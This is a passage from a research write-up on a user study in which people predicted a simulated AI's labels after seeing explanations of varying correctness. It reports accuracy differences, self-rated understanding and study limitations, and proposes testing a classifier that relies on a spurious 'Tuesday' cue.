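| Explanation correct | Mean accuracy | Difference from fully correct (95% interval) | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | −6.6 points (−14.8 to 1.7) | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | −14.6 (−22.2 to −7.0) | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | −16.5 (−24.0 to −9.0) | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy clearly fell at 70 and 55 percent, with little difference between those two groups. The comparison of 85 with 100 percent was inconclusive because the interval includes both no loss and a loss of almost 15 points. Baer and colleagues had planned for a standard deviation of about 17 points, but it was 24 in the group with fully correct explanations, so the study had less power than intended for this comparison.

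The scores in that group varied so much because many people learned almost nothing. Of the 51 participants, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 lines correctly, while many of the others stayed near chance. Only 12 of those 23 correctly described the pattern the AI responded to. Some of the other 11 may have learned it without being able to put it into words.

Participants also rated the explanations. With fully correct explanations, 59 percent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Agreement was 40 percent at 70 percent correctness and 37 percent at 55 percent correctness, although these groups predicted little better than chance. The ratings correlated with accuracy when the explanations were fully correct (0.28 to 0.43, depending on the question), but most correlations in the other groups were close to zero. This pattern is tentative because each group had only about 50 people, and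 the true value of the 0.28 correlation could be from about 0 to 0.5. If the pattern holds, people's ratings are informative only when the explanations are correct, and an experimenter usually doesn't know whether they are.

The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether a misplaced band misled people or just failed to help them. The simulated AI was also always right, so a correct explanation was right about both the AI and the task. Baer and colleagues suggest varying these two kinds of correctness separately in future work, because an accurate explanation of a flawed model is right about the model but wrong about the task.

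The classifier that relies on "Tuesday" is such a model. People could study 20 of its labelled reviews with highlights, then predict its labels for 20 new ones. The new set should include reviews like "We arrived on Tuesday to a warm welcome", which is positive but which the classifier labels "negative". People who have learned the cue will predict that label, while those who simply read the review will not. A second group should see the same reviews and labels without highlights, since people might notice the pattern from the labels alone.
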